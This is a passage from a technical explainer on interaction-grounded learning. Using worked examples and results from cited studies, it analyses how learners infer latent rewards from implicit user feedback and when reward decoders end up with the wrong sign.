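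The condition can also fail when random choice looks poor, if the learner's own policies are weak. Suppose the learner can tell from each context only that one action is bad, and knows nothing about the other three. Its best policy picks among those three and earns 1/3, while its worst always takes the bad action and earns 0. These rewards sum to 1/3, which is less than 0.5, so the reversed pair scores higher, at 0.20 against about 0.07. This happens because the learner can find a bad action more reliably than a good one, and the contrast favours whichever it can find more reliably.

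In practice, policies often fall well short of perfect. Xie and colleagues (2022) tested a simple linear learner on 271 classification data sets with at least three labels. Even when it observed the true rewards, it was right only 58% of the time on average. On a task with three equally common labels, random choice is right a third of the time. If the best policy on that task is right 58% of the time, the exact condition holds only if the worst policy is right about 9% of the time.

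The baseline can also be a policy known to be good. Suppose an existing controller takes the good action 90% of the time, and so gets chirps 82% of the time. Other policies could raise the chirp rate by at most 8 points, or lower it by as much as 72. Since the controller is good, the larger change must be for the worse, so chirps must mean approval. The learner would keep the pair with the smaller of the two maxima. As Xie and colleagues note, the designer must know whether the baseline is good or poor. A policy that earns either 0 or 1 doesn't help if nobody knows which it earns.

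### A rare sound need not be a good one

If random choice seldom succeeds, the rarer sound means success, as long as the user doesn't also make that sound for other reasons. In the original example, the user chirps after 30% of random choices, so this rule correctly identifies the chirp as the sound for success.

Suppose the user still chirps 90% of the time after a good action, but now also chirps 50% of the time after a bad one. Under random choice, the chirp rate is

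0.25 · 0.9 + 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.6.

Good outcomes are still rare, but chirps are now more common than buzzes. A learner using a "rare means good" rule would pick the buzz and then avoid the good action altogether.

The contrast still works because the good action scores higher. Always taking it raises the chirp rate from 60% to 90%, a score of 0.30, while always taking a bad action raises the buzz rate from 40% to 50%, a score of 0.10.

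Under the baseline policy, the decoder's average output is ψ₀ + V(π_base) · Δψ, where ψ₀ is its average output after bad actions. Because ψ₀ could be anything, the designer can't tell from a low V(π_base) whether this total is high or low. The contrast subtracts out ψ₀, so it depends only on how the sounds change when the policy changes.

### The digit test

The handwritten-digit test from the first section, in which the IGL learner averaged 82.2% accuracy over 16 trials, used this contrast.

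The task suits the method well because it has ten actions, so a random choice is right only a tenth of the time. The feedback is an image of a one or a zero, and a good decoder can tell the two apart almost perfectly. With a slope close to 1, the correct pair scores about 0.9 and the reversed pair about 0.1.

The results suggest that the learner got the sign right in every trial. A learner with a reversed decoder would learn to choose wrong answers and score close to 0%. One such trial among the 16 would have pushed the standard deviation of the accuracies above 20 points, but the actual figure was only about four. The 3.4-point gap between the IGL and bandit learners therefore reflects imperfect decoding and training rather than occasional reversals. The test is weak evidence about harder cases, where the scores of the two pairs are closer.

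### Using mutual information to find the decoder

The contrast objective trains the policy and decoder together. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) first trains the decoder with a different objective, then uses its output as the reward for an ordinary bandit learner.

Their objective uses mutual information, written I(U; V), which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Let R_ψ be the decoded reward, a 0 or 1 drawn with the probability that the decoder gives. The decoder minimises

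I(Y; X, A | R_ψ) − β · I(X, A; R_ψ).

The first term is the information that the context and action carry about the feedback once the decoded reward is known. Under conditional independence, this term would be zero for the true latent reward. The second term is the information that the context and action carry about the decoded reward, and the weight β sets how strongly the objective favours it. Hu and colleagues usually set β to 10 in their tests. Because both terms are difficult to compute for images, they train two further networks to estimate them while training the decoder.

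In the chirp-and-buzz example we can calculate both terms. With uniform choice, knowing the context and action reduces the uncertainty about the sound from 0.88 bits to 0.47 bits, so they carry 0.41 bits of information about it. This gives the following scores for β = 10:

| Decoder | First term (bits) | Second term before weighting (bits) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts chirps as 1 | 0 | 0.41 | −4.1 |
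| Counts buzzes as 1 | 0 | 0.41 | −4.1 |
| Always returns 1 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |

The objective rules out the useless decoder but always gives the correct and reversed decoders the same score, because mutual information doesn't change when we rename the values of a variable.

Hu and colleagues therefore choose the sign in a separate step after training. They average the outputs of ψ and 1 − ψ under the policy that collected the data, and keep the function whose average is below 0.5. They justify this by assuming that the data-collecting policy has a low true reward, so their method needs the same kind of outside knowledge as the contrast.

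It also uses that knowledge less safely. In the original example, the chirp decoder averages 0.3 and the buzz decoder 0.7, so the rule keeps the chirp decoder, which is correct. But for the user who also chirps after half of all bad actions, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the rule keeps the buzz decoder, and a policy trained on it would never take the good action. The rule amounts to "rare means good" and fails for the same reason as that rule.

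The rule is safe if the decoder is perfect. With a slope of 1, ψ₀ is 0, so the correct decoder's average output equals the baseline's true value and the reversed decoder's equals 1 minus that value. Xie and colleagues used a similar test in 2022, but they assumed that the decoder class contains a perfect decoder. If the decoder is imperfect, a learner could instead train a policy on each of the two decoders and compare their contrasts. For the user who chirps often, these are 0.30 and 0.10, so the learner would choose the chirp decoder.

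### Results with noisy feedback

Hu and colleagues tested their method on the same digit task, again with 60,000 examples and 16 trials. Without added noise, it reached 81.6%, about the same as the 2021 method's 82.2%.

In theory, the weight β should make no difference for a decoder that reads only the feedback. If the class contains a decoder that makes the first term zero, any such decoder provably minimises the whole objective. In practice, however, setting β to 0 lowered accuracy to 55.7% and raised its standard deviation from 7.9 to 27.3 points. Letting the decoder read the context and action as well as the feedback also lowered accuracy, from 81.6% to 62.5%.

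They then replaced a small share of the feedback images with other images. In one version, the replacement was a handwritten "t" after a right answer and an "f" after a wrong one. In three others, it was a digit that depended on the reward together with the action, the context or both. The table gives the range of average accuracy across the four kinds of noise:

| Share of feedback replaced | 2021 method | Mutual-information method |
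|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.4–25.0% | 65.2–73.6% |
| 20% | 15.1–21.0% | 62.7–68.8% |
| 30% | 16.4–24.6% | 42.8–57.8% |

The new method did much better, though its results varied widely, with standard deviations of 10 to 24 points.

Hu and colleagues argue that the 2021 method collapses because noise makes the feedback after right and wrong answers similar, so the identifiability assumption easily fails. This can't fully explain the collapse at 10% noise. With noise that uses the letters "t" and "f", which leaves conditional independence intact, a decoder that returns 1 for an image of a one and 0 for everything else still has a slope of 0.9. A perfect policy would then have a contrast of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the assumption would hold with a margin of 0.71. When the noise depends on the context, a wrong answer can bring an image of a one, which is their example of confusing feedback, but this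 happens after only about 1% of wrong answers.

So at that noise level the correct pair still has by far the highest contrast, and the 2021 method must have failed to find it. Training is a likely cause. Hu and colleagues suspect that their own results vary widely because of the networks' starting values and because several networks are trained together, a difficulty the 2021 paper also reported.

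## What changes when the feedback also shows which action was taken?

The contrast between a policy and a baseline works only if a chirp means the same thing after every action. Often it doesn't, because people react to what a machine does as well as to whether it was right. In the number-guessing game from the first section, the scanner picks up the brain's response to seeing a particular number as well as its judgment of that number.

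### Traces of the action

Xie and colleagues give the example of an eye tracker that lets a person with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, type by looking at letters. The tracker acts by adjusting its calibration. The person's gaze then depends both on the adjustment itself and on whether they managed to type the letter they wanted. Feedback from ordinary web pages has the same problem. Maghakian and colleagues cite a study in which the time people spent on a page depended on its topic, readability and length as well as on their satisfaction.

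Scalp recordings carry such traces too. In *Tuning characteristics of low-frequency EEG to positions and velocities*, Kobler, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2018) had 15 volunteers do tracking tasks, including one done with the eyes alone, and predicted positions and velocities from the EEG with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4. Part of such a signal may come from the eyes. *Competing Visual Cues Revealed by Electroencephalography* attributes its success in decoding an object's direction mainly to the eye movements of people following it. Even two correct actions can produce different reactions. In *You Have Reached Your Destination*, a classifier distinguished brain responses to movements that approached a target from responses to movements that reached it, and was right 66.5% of the time in one task and 68.0% in another.

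A decoder trained to detect errors can instead learn to detect which action was taken. Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, studied four people with spinal cord injuries who moved a cursor using electrodes implanted in the brain. In most sessions the cursor's errors tended to go in one direction, so the error detector might have been detecting direction instead. They ruled this out by checking that it detected errors, and did not flag correct movements, in every direction. Iturrate and colleagues guarded against the same problem by including every direction among both the correct and the incorrect training movements, and their decoder then distinguished directions no better than chance. Both methods required knowing where the target was, and an IGL learner doesn't know that.

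### Why a single contrast fails

Suppose each of the machine's four actions is the good one in a quarter of contexts, and the user reverses the code after the fourth action only. After that action, the user chirps with probability 0.1 if it was good and 0.9 if it was bad. Random choice now draws chirps 40% of the time. Three very different policies get the same contrast:

| Policy | True value | Decoder counts | Decoded return | Baseline's decoded return | Contrast |
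|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the good action | 1 | Chirps | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Always the fourth action | 0.25 | Chirps | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Always a bad action from the first three | 0 | Buzzes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

No pair scores higher than 0.3, so the learner has no reason to prefer the perfect policy to the one that is always wrong.

In an example by Xie and colleagues, the perfect policy loses. There are ten equally common contexts and ten actions, both numbered 1 to 10, and an action is right when its number matches the context's. The feedback is y = (a + r) mod 10, where a is the action's number and r is 1 if the action is right and 0 if it is wrong. So a wrong action returns its own number and a right action returns the next number up, with 10 written as 0 and 11 as 1.

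Under random choice, each number appears as feedback with probability 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.1. The perfect policy takes each action equally often and is always right, so it also produces each number with probability 0.1. Any decoder that reads only the feedback therefore has the same average under both policies, and the perfect policy's contrast is 0.

The policy that always chooses action 1 is wrong in nine contexts out of ten, so it receives feedback 1 with probability 0.9. With a decoder that returns 1 for feedback 1 and 0 for anything else, its contrast is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although it is right no more often than random choice. The paper reports 0.9 for this policy, using a decoder that returns 1 only for feedback 2, but that calculation treats action 1 as right in every context. Under the example's rule, feedback 2 appears only 10% of the time, so that decoder gives a contrast of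 0. The correction doesn't affect the conclusion, because 0.8 is the highest contrast available and no policy that reaches it is right in more than two of the ten contexts.

Even if the decoder reads the action as well as the feedback, the single contrast can still score a wrong pair above the correct one. In the original chirp-and-buzz example, a decoder could return 1 whenever the learner takes the third action, whatever the user does. Always taking that action would then score 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, more than the correct pair's 0.60.

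### Fitting a decoder for each action

The 2022 method, action-inclusive IGL, avoids this by splitting the log by action and learning a separate decoder from each part. In the rounds where the learner took the third action, for example, any trace of that action in the feedback is the same every time, so the decoder can't mistake it for a reward.

The method still needs an independence assumption, though a weaker one than before. The feedback must be independent of the context, given the reward and the action. Maghakian and colleagues point out that, for a recommender system, this allows reactions to differ from item to item but requires all users to react alike.

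For each action, the learner looks for the predictor f and decoder ψ with the largest covariance, as described earlier. Agreement alone would not be enough, because f and ψ could agree by always returning 0.

To see why this finds the reward, we can consider only the rounds in which the learner chose uniformly and took one particular action. Let p be the share of contexts in which that action is good. Let f₁ and f₀ be the predictor's average outputs when r is 1 and 0, and let ψ₁ and ψ₀ be the decoder's.

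1. Split the average product by the reward. Once the reward is fixed, the context and feedback are independent, so each group's average product is the product of its averages: E[f · ψ] = p · f₁ · ψ₁ + (1 − p) · f₀ · ψ₀.
2. Split the separate averages in the same way: E[f] = p · f₁ + (1 − p) · f₀ and E[ψ] = p · ψ₁ + (1 − p) · ψ₀.
3. Multiply those two together: E[f] · E[ψ] = p² · f₁ · ψ₁ + (1 − p)² · f₀ · ψ₀ + p(1 − p) · (f₁ · ψ₀ + f₀ · ψ₁).
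4. Subtract this from the first line. Since p − p² and (1 − p) − (1 − p)² both equal p(1 − p), what remains is

Cov(f, ψ) = p(1 − p) · (f₁ − f₀) · (ψ₁ − ψ₀).

The last factor is the decoder's slope for this action, and the middle factor is the predictor's. The learner can't change p, so it maximises the covariance by making both slopes as large as possible. For the third action in the original example, the maximum is 0.25 · 0.75 · 1 · 0.8 = 0.15, as calculated earlier. The code is reversed after the fourth action, but a decoder that counts buzzes gives that action the same 0.15.

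The formula also shows when the method has nothing to learn from. If an action is good in every context or in none, p(1 − p) is zero. If the context doesn't help predict whether the action will be good, f₁ − f₀ is zero for every predictor. In both cases the covariance is zero, however well the decoder separates the reactions. A learner that observed its rewards could still find out which action was good most often.

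Reversing both functions still leaves the covariance unchanged, so the learner ends up with one unresolved sign per action.

### Testing the sign of each decoder

Xie and colleagues choose the signs by averaging each decoder's output over the rounds in which a baseline policy takes the corresponding action. If the average exceeds one half, they replace ψ with 1 − ψ. Hu and colleagues apply the same rule to their single decoder.

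This test assumes that, for each action, the designer has a baseline policy that takes the action reasonably often. When the policy takes that action, it must be right either clearly less than half or clearly more than half of the time, and the designer must know which. If it is right more than half of the time, the test is reversed, and the decoder is kept if its average is above one half. Different actions can have different baselines, and the learner doesn't need to run any of them, because it can reweight a log of uniform choices to match.

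If uniform choice is the baseline for every action, the assumption is that each action is right in fewer than half of all contexts. This differs from requiring random choice to do badly overall. If exactly one of four actions is good in each context, random choice always earns 0.25, but the same action might still be right in most contexts.

Suppose the four actions are right in 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of contexts, and the user follows the original code, so the correct decoder counts chirps in each case. That decoder's average output is 0.1 + 0.8 · p.

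| Action | Share of contexts in which it is good | Correct decoder's average | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.58 | Reversed |
| Second | 20% | 0.26 | Kept |
| Third | 10% | 0.18 | Kept |
| Fourth | 10% | 0.18 | Kept |

The learner now reads feedback on the first action backwards and feedback on the others correctly. As in the earlier example with one reversed decoder, a learner that breaks ties at random picks the good action a quarter of the time when that action is the first one, and half the time otherwise. Its policy earns 0.6 · 0.25 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.35. A policy that ignored the user and always took the first action would have earned 0.6.

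A designer who knew that the first action was usually right could prevent this by reversing the test. Using an old control program that tended to take the first action in the wrong situations would also prevent it. If that program were right only 30% of the times it took the first action, the correct decoder would average 0.34 on those rounds and pass the test.

The factor p(1 − p) in the covariance is largest when p is one half, so an action that is right about half the time gives the strongest signal for fitting a decoder but, under uniform choice, no signal for choosing the decoder's sign.

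Noise can also make the test give the wrong answer, as the last section showed with the user who chirps after half of all bad actions as well as after good ones. The original user makes mistakes at the same rate after good and bad actions, so the dividing line stays at one half.

### Classification tasks

Xie and colleagues tested the method on the 271 classification data sets mentioned in the last section, which come from the public collection OpenML. The context is an example, the action is a label for it, and the reward is 1 if the label is right. The feedback is the pair (a, r), made up of the action's number and the reward, but the learner isn't told which is which. All the learners used simple linear models, and the accuracies are averages over 20 trials.

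| Data sets | Rewards observed | 2021 method | Action-inclusive method | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 271 | 58.0% | 15.7% | 35.7% | 25.3% |
| The 83 with at least 70,000 examples | 58.4% | 11.9% | 50.1% | 22.6% |

The earlier method did worse than always giving the same well-chosen answer. It could have used a decoder that uses r and not a, but its objective doesn't favour such a decoder. On a task with ten labels where the best learnable policy is right 58% of the time, a decoder of this kind scores 0.58 − 0.1 = 0.48. A decoder that responds only to the number of the last action scores 0.9 when the learner always takes that action. This probably explains most of the failure.

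The action-inclusive method's results depended heavily on the amount of data. On one data set with three labels and a million examples, it was right 92.6% of the time, against 92.7% for the learner that observed its rewards. On 26 data sets with only 150 examples and three equally common labels, it averaged about 35%, barely above chance, while the learner that observed its rewards averaged 84%. Of the properties Xie and colleagues examined, the number of examples per action best predicted whether the method would come close to that learner.

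More data didn't help when the contexts were uninformative. On three data sets with a million examples each, the method was right 12.0%, 13.5% and 4.8% of the time. The learner that observed its rewards was right 29.9%, 30.5% and 33.4% of the time, about what it would get by always choosing the most common label. This fits the covariance formula, because f₁ − f₀ is close to zero when the context barely predicts the label.

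Xie and colleagues chose the data sets to satisfy the method's assumption, keeping only those with at least three labels and none that covered more than half of the examples. The results therefore don't show how often real tasks would satisfy it. In one data set close to that limit, a label covers 49.6% of the 5,880 examples, so the correct decoder for that label averages just under one half. The method reached 65.3% there, against 87.8% with rewards observed. On another data set of the same size, whose most common label covers 44.5%, it reached 83.5% against 97.6%. The gap was larger on the data set nearer the limit, as one would expect, but results on both varied so much between trials that the comparison is only suggestive.

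In one version of the handwritten-digit task, the feedback depended on both the answer and the reward. After answer a, the learner received an image of the digit (a + 6r − 3) mod 10, where r is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. An image of a 2 therefore means "wrong" after the answer 5 and "right" after the answer 9. The action-inclusive method named 83.6% of digits correctly, compared with 9.2% for the 2021 method and 87.6% with rewards observed. When the image depended only on the reward, both IGL methods reached 86.1%, so allowing for feedback that depends on the action did not reduce accuracy on this task when the feedback didn't depend on it.

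### A simulated brain scanner

The same paper also includes an experiment with the number-guessing game, using a simulator that generates brain activity from real human recordings. In each of 666 rounds, a simulated person imagined a 7, an 8 or a 9. The context was the brain activity during imagining, measured at 64 points in the parietal cortex. The learner displayed a guess, and the feedback was a weighted average of two further signals from the same points, one for seeing the displayed number and one for judging whether it matched the imagined number.

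| Feedback noise | 2021 method | Action-inclusive method |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32.6% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 33.8% | 76.6% |
| 10% | 33.3% | 64.3% |

The earlier method did no better than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The action-inclusive method learned the task without any labelled brain responses, but its accuracy fell quickly as the noise increased.

Feedback from a real brain could be harder to decode than the simulated feedback. The simulated feedback reflected only the displayed number and the judgment of it, but a person who has just seen a wrong guess may still be thinking of the right number. If the recording contained a trace of that number, the feedback would depend on the context, which would violate even the weaker independence assumption.

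## What if each user signals approval in a different way?

The methods described so far let the meaning of a reaction vary with the action, but not with the user. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) gives the example of a dog that wags its tail in excitement about dinner and a cat that wags its tail in outrage at being served kibble. A learner that feeds both animals has to interpret tail-wagging differently for each.

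### One sign for two users

Suppose two users share the chirp-and-buzz machine equally, and the context includes which of them is present. The first user follows the original code. The second reverses it, chirping with probability 0.1 after the good action and 0.9 after a bad one.

When actions are chosen at random, the first user chirps 30% of the time and the second 70%, or 50% overall. Under the perfect policy, the first user chirps 90% of the time and the second 10%, which is also 50% overall. A decoder that uses only the sound therefore gives the perfect policy a contrast of 0. The highest possible contrast is 0.4. One policy that achieves it always takes the good action for the first user and a bad action for the second, so both users chirp 90% of the time.

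Fitting a decoder for each action doesn't help. If each action is the good one in a quarter of contexts, every chirp-counting decoder averages 0.5 under random choice. That is exactly the flip test's threshold, and either answer from the test would be wrong for one of the users.

The learner needs a separate sign for each user. It could fit a decoder for each user, as the 2022 method does for each action. But this would require a decoder for every context, and there may be infinitely many contexts, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Provably Efficient Interaction-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, the published version of their 2024 paper. A chatbot, for example, rarely receives exactly the same conversation twice.

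Another option is to keep the single contrast and give its decoder the user's identity as an input along with the sound. In principle this works. The policy can't change which user it faces, so the contrast becomes an average of separate contrasts, one per user, and the correct pair again scores 0.6 in the example. But the reversed pair is a local maximum for each user separately, so training could get stuck with the pair reversed for any combination of users.

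### Predicting the action from the reaction

Maghakian and colleagues proposed a different training task, in which the learner predicts its own action from the context and the feedback. They call this inverse kinematics, a robotics term for working out a robot's movements from other data, such as the position of its arm. The learner knows which action it took in every round, so it can train an ordinary classifier with those actions as the correct answers.

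The method assumes that feedback is independent of the action, given the context and the reward. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* explains that, for a recommender system, this lets different people express satisfaction in different ways, but each person must express it in the same way for all content. The feedback can then help predict the action only through the reward. If a user's feedback makes one action a more likely guess than before, that action must differ from the others in how likely it is to please that user.

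A rare reaction can be uninformative. Suppose a user coughs in 2% of rounds, whatever the machine does. After a cough, each of the four actions still has probability 0.25, so the learner infers nothing from it. The "rare means good" rule does worse here, because it would wrongly treat any uncommon sound as approval. A signal is useful to the learner if it depends strongly on the action, although AIhub's account describes the method as learning which signals are rare for each user.

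Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that real reactions often depend on the content as well as the person. They call the problem intractable if feedback can depend arbitrarily on both. In that case, a user who chirps at the first action and buzzes at the second might value them equally, because the user's code could differ between the two actions.

### The posterior under uniform choice

The posterior is the probability of each action after the learner has observed the feedback, and the prior is its probability beforehand. Let R(x, a) be the chance that action a is good in context x, and let S(x) be the sum of R(x, a) over all K actions. Maghakian et al. and Zhang et al. derive the following posterior for a learner that chooses uniformly.

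1. Apply Bayes' rule: P(a | x, y) = P(a | x) · P(y | x, a) / P(y | x).
2. Split the chance of the feedback by the reward: P(y | x, a) = R(x, a) · P(y | x, r = 1) + (1 − R(x, a)) · P(y | x, r = 0). The independence assumption removes the action from the two probabilities on the right.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to each reward value: P(y | x, r) / P(y | x) = P(r | x, y) / P(r | x).
4. Use the uniform choice. Each action has prior 1/K, so P(r = 1 | x) = S(x)/K and P(r = 0 | x) = (K − S(x))/K. The factors of K cancel, leaving

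P(a | x, y) = P(r = 1 | x, y) · R(x, a) / S(x) + P(r = 0 | x, y) · (1 − R(x, a)) / (K − S(x)).

The posterior is the sum of two terms, and in each one a reward decoder multiplies a quantity that depends on the actions' chances of reward. The posterior can be observed, at least with unlimited data, but it doesn't determine the decoders or the quantities they multiply. The mirror-world swap exchanges the two terms without changing their sum, and Maghakian and colleagues note that it is possible in each context separately.

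The relative scale of the two parts is also undetermined. The original user, who sometimes makes the wrong sound, produces the same posterior as the user from an earlier section who never makes the wrong sound but whose preferences vary. Maghakian and colleagues remove this second ambiguity by assuming that anyone who knows the user's code can work out the reward exactly from the feedback.

### More than twice the prior

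Here we use the variant in which the user never makes the wrong sound, because it satisfies this assumption. In one context, the first action is good with probability 0.9 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. The user always makes one sound to approve and the other to disapprove, and the learner doesn't know which is which.

The sum S is 0.9 + 3 · 0.1 = 1.2, and K − S is 2.8. The posterior probability of an action is R/1.2 after approval and (1 − R)/2.8 after disapproval.

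| Action | Chance that it is good | Prior | Posterior after approval | Posterior after disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.036 |
| Each of the others | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.321 |

Maghakian and colleagues set the decoded reward to 1 if the posterior of the action the learner took is more than twice its prior, and to 0 otherwise. Twice the prior is 0.5 here, and only one entry is above that, so the learner records a reward only when it takes the first action and the user approves. The learner doesn't need to be given the meaning of each sound, because it can apply the same rule to the posterior for either a chirp or a buzz.

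The rule misses some rewards. When the learner takes the second action and the user approves, the posterior is 0.083, so the decoded reward is 0 although the true reward is 1. After approval, the ratio of posterior to prior equals the action's chance of being good divided by the average chance over all actions. The rule therefore counts an approval only if the action's chance of being good is more than twice the average. In the example, under random choice, the true reward averages 0.3 per round and the decoded reward averages 0.9 · 0.25 = 0.225, so the rule misses a quarter of the rewards.

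The method never infers a reward from disapproval, as long as choosing at random succeeds less than half the time in that context. After disapproval, the posterior is (1 − R)/(K − S), which is at most 1/(K − S). If S is less than K/2, this is less than 2/K, which is twice the prior.

Missing some rewards does no harm if the rule counts every reward for the best action, as it does here. Any policy's decoded return is at most its true return, which is at most the best policy's true return. The best policy's decoded return equals its true return, so no other policy can have a higher decoded return. In the example, a policy that takes the first action with probability q has a decoded return 0.1 · (1 − q) below its true return, and this gap closes as the policy improves. Zhang and colleagues observed the same pattern in a 2026 simulation, where one action was good with probability 0.9 and four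 with probability 0.1, and the user's code was reversed in one of two contexts. The decoded reward stayed slightly below the true reward until late in training, when the two met.

### Conditions for the rule to work

The "twice the prior" rule can miss every reward. Suppose the four actions are good with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Their sum is 1, so the first action's posterior after approval is 0.4, which is below 0.5. The learner decodes every reward as 0 and can't tell that the first action is the best.

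Zhang and colleagues fixed this in 2024 by adjusting the threshold to what the designer knows about the rewards. They require two numbers, α and θ, for which the following holds in every context:

- the chances R(x, a) sum to at most α, where α is less than K/2;
- at least one action is good with probability θ or more, where θ is greater than α/(K − α).

The decoded reward is 1 if the posterior is at least θ/α, and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and θ = 0.4, the example above meets both conditions, since α/(K − α) is 1/3. After approval, the first action's posterior just reaches the threshold of 0.4. After disapproval, the largest posterior is 0.8/3, or about 0.27, so the decoded reward is still 0 for every action.

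The proof has two cases. After disapproval, every posterior is at most 1/(K − α), which is less than θ/α by the second condition. After approval, the best action's posterior is its chance of being good divided by S. This is at least θ/α because that chance is at least θ and S is at most α. So the rule never reports a reward that didn't occur, and it is exact for the best action.

The two thresholds are closely related. In a test with chatbot answers, Zhang and colleagues set θ to 1 and α to K/2, which gives a threshold of 2/K, or twice the prior.

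These conditions limit how many actions can be good in each context. The flip test for separate action decoders, with random choice as its baseline, instead limited how often each action could be good across contexts. In the last section, that test failed on a machine whose first action was right in 60% of contexts. Inverse kinematics can handle that machine because only one of the four actions is good in each context, but it can't handle a user whose code depends on the action.

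The "twice the prior" rule also fails when the sounds are too ambiguous. One user from an earlier section chirps 90% of the time after the good action and 50% of the time after any other. A chirp raises the good action's posterior to only 0.375, and a buzz raises each bad action's to 0.3125. Both are below 0.5, so the rule detects no rewards. The contrast gives the correct sign for this user.

### When most actions are good

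We can now reverse the example. The first action is good with probability 0.1 and the other three with probability 0.9, so S is 2.8. The posteriors are the same as before, but the columns have changed places:

| Action | Chance that it is good | Posterior after approval | Posterior after disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.750 |
| Each of the others | 0.9 | 0.321 | 0.083 |

The only entry above 0.5 is now the one for the first action followed by disapproval. The learner therefore records a reward when it takes the first action and the user disapproves, and records nothing when the user approves, so it learns to take the first action every time. It then records an average reward of 0.9 per round but earns only 0.1, while choosing at random would have earned 0.7.

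AIhub says rewards need to be rare because if the dog were consistently happy with random actions, "there wouldn't be much to learn". The outcome in the example is worse, because when nearly everything pleases the dog, the learner finds and performs the one action the dog hates.

The assumption applies to each context separately, so it can also hold for some users and fail for others. If a fussy user and an easygoing one shared a machine, the learner would serve the first well and the second very badly. This could happen even if random choice succeeded less than half the time on average across both users.

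### Where good outcomes are rare

The conditions hold most clearly when a task has one right answer among many. When the task is to name a handwritten digit, for example, α = 1, θ = 1 and K = 10. The conditions also hold when more than one answer is right, but fewer than half are. If exactly three of twenty possible tags apply to each photo, α = 3 and θ = 1.

Recommendation can look similar, because people ignore most of what a recommender system shows them. But people seldom react with strong dislike either, so a rare reaction could be a complaint. Maghakian and colleagues therefore add a third reward value.

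A choice between chatbot answers may or may not qualify. Zhang and colleagues tested questions with five candidate answers each, one from a fairly capable language model and four from a much smaller one. They treated the capable model's answer as good and the others as bad, so a random choice was right a fifth of the time. If all five answers came from the capable model, most of them might be acceptable, and the learner could end up preferring the worst.

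With two actions, the "twice the prior" rule can't work, because twice the prior is 1 and no probability exceeds 1. The conditions on α and θ exclude the usual case of one good action and one bad one, whose chances sum to exactly K/2. They allow two actions with chances of, say, 0.7 and 0.1, where the user is so hard to please that random choice does poorly.

If the designer knows which actions are poor, a different prior can help. The derivation by Maghakian and colleagues allows any rule for choosing actions that succeeds less than half the time in each context. In the reversed example, a learner that takes the first action 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time succeeds 34% of the time. After approval, each of the other actions has a posterior of 0.09/0.34 (about 0.26), more than twice its prior of 0.1. After disapproval, no action reaches twice its prior. The decoding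 rule now interprets every approval of a good action correctly. This is the same remedy as choosing a poor baseline for the contrast.

### Logs from a good policy

A system already in use usually chooses good actions, so rewards are not rare in its log. When a learner collects its own data, rewards also stop being rare as its policy improves.

In the original variant, the first action is good with probability 0.9. If the policy takes it 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the user approves in 78% of rounds. After disapproval, each of the other actions has a posterior of 0.045/0.22, or about 0.20, four times its prior of 0.05. The rule would therefore treat disapproval of a bad action as a reward, and a policy that had nearly learned the task would start to unlearn it.

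To prevent this, Maghakian and colleagues weight each round by 1/(K · P(a | x)) when training the action predictor, where P(a | x) is the policy's probability of choosing the action. Rounds with the first action get a weight of about 0.29, and rounds with any other action get a weight of 5. The weighted log looks as if the learner had chosen actions uniformly, so the posteriors return to those in the first table. The policy must still try every action occasionally, because weighting can't correct for an action that never appears in the log.

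The full procedure runs online. In each round, the learner takes an action and observes the feedback. The predictor then estimates the probability of that action under uniform choice. The learner compares this estimate with 2/K to decode the reward, passes the reward to an ordinary bandit algorithm, and updates the predictor with the weighted round. Small errors can push the estimate across the 2/K threshold, a weakness discussed in a later section.

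### A hundred users and a hundred words

Maghakian and colleagues tested the method on Covertype, a collection of map data for patches of forest. The context described a patch, the action was to name its type of tree cover, and the latent reward was 1 for the right type. They assigned each example to one of 100 simulated users, included the user's identity in the context, and had each user respond with one of 100 words.

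Half of the words were "good" and half were "bad". Half of the users answered a right guess with a good word and a wrong guess with a bad one, while the other half did the opposite. The learner had no information about which words were good or which users reversed them. The idea for the reversal came from words whose meanings have shifted, such as "terrific", which once meant "inspiring terror".

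The action predictor represented each user and each word as a point in a plane. After training, the users' points had separated cleanly into two groups, one for each convention, and the words' points had also separated into two groups. The predictor could combine evidence across users, since what it learned about a word from one user's reactions also helped it interpret other users who said the same word. A method that had to find each user's sign separately would have faced 2^100 possible assignments.

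That sharing was possible because the simulated users had only two conventions, which were exact opposites. Anyone who knew a user's convention could also infer the reward from the words without error, and each patch had only one right answer, so the simulation met the method's main assumptions by design.

In a test on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues made the signal for approval depend on the digit shown instead of the user. If the learner named the digit correctly, it received an image of the next digit up, and if it was wrong, an image of the next digit down, with 9 and 0 treated as neighbours. An image of a 5 therefore meant "right" after a 4 and "wrong" after a 6. After 60,000 rounds, the better of their two algorithms named about 90% of new digits correctly. Because this test also had only one right answer among ten, it doesn't show how well the method would work with users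 who approve more often.

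## What goes wrong when the reward has more than two values?

A two-valued reward gives the same value to an item the user ignores and one they hate. Maghakian and colleagues began to doubt the two-valued model when their learner, on data from a real product, sometimes maximised signals with an obviously negative meaning.

### How a learner comes to seek disapproval

Suppose the user of the four-action machine now has three reactions: a chirp when pleased (true reward 1), a buzz when annoyed (−1), and silence when indifferent (0). In one context, the first action pleases the user 80% of the time, the second annoys them 90% of the time, and they are otherwise indifferent.

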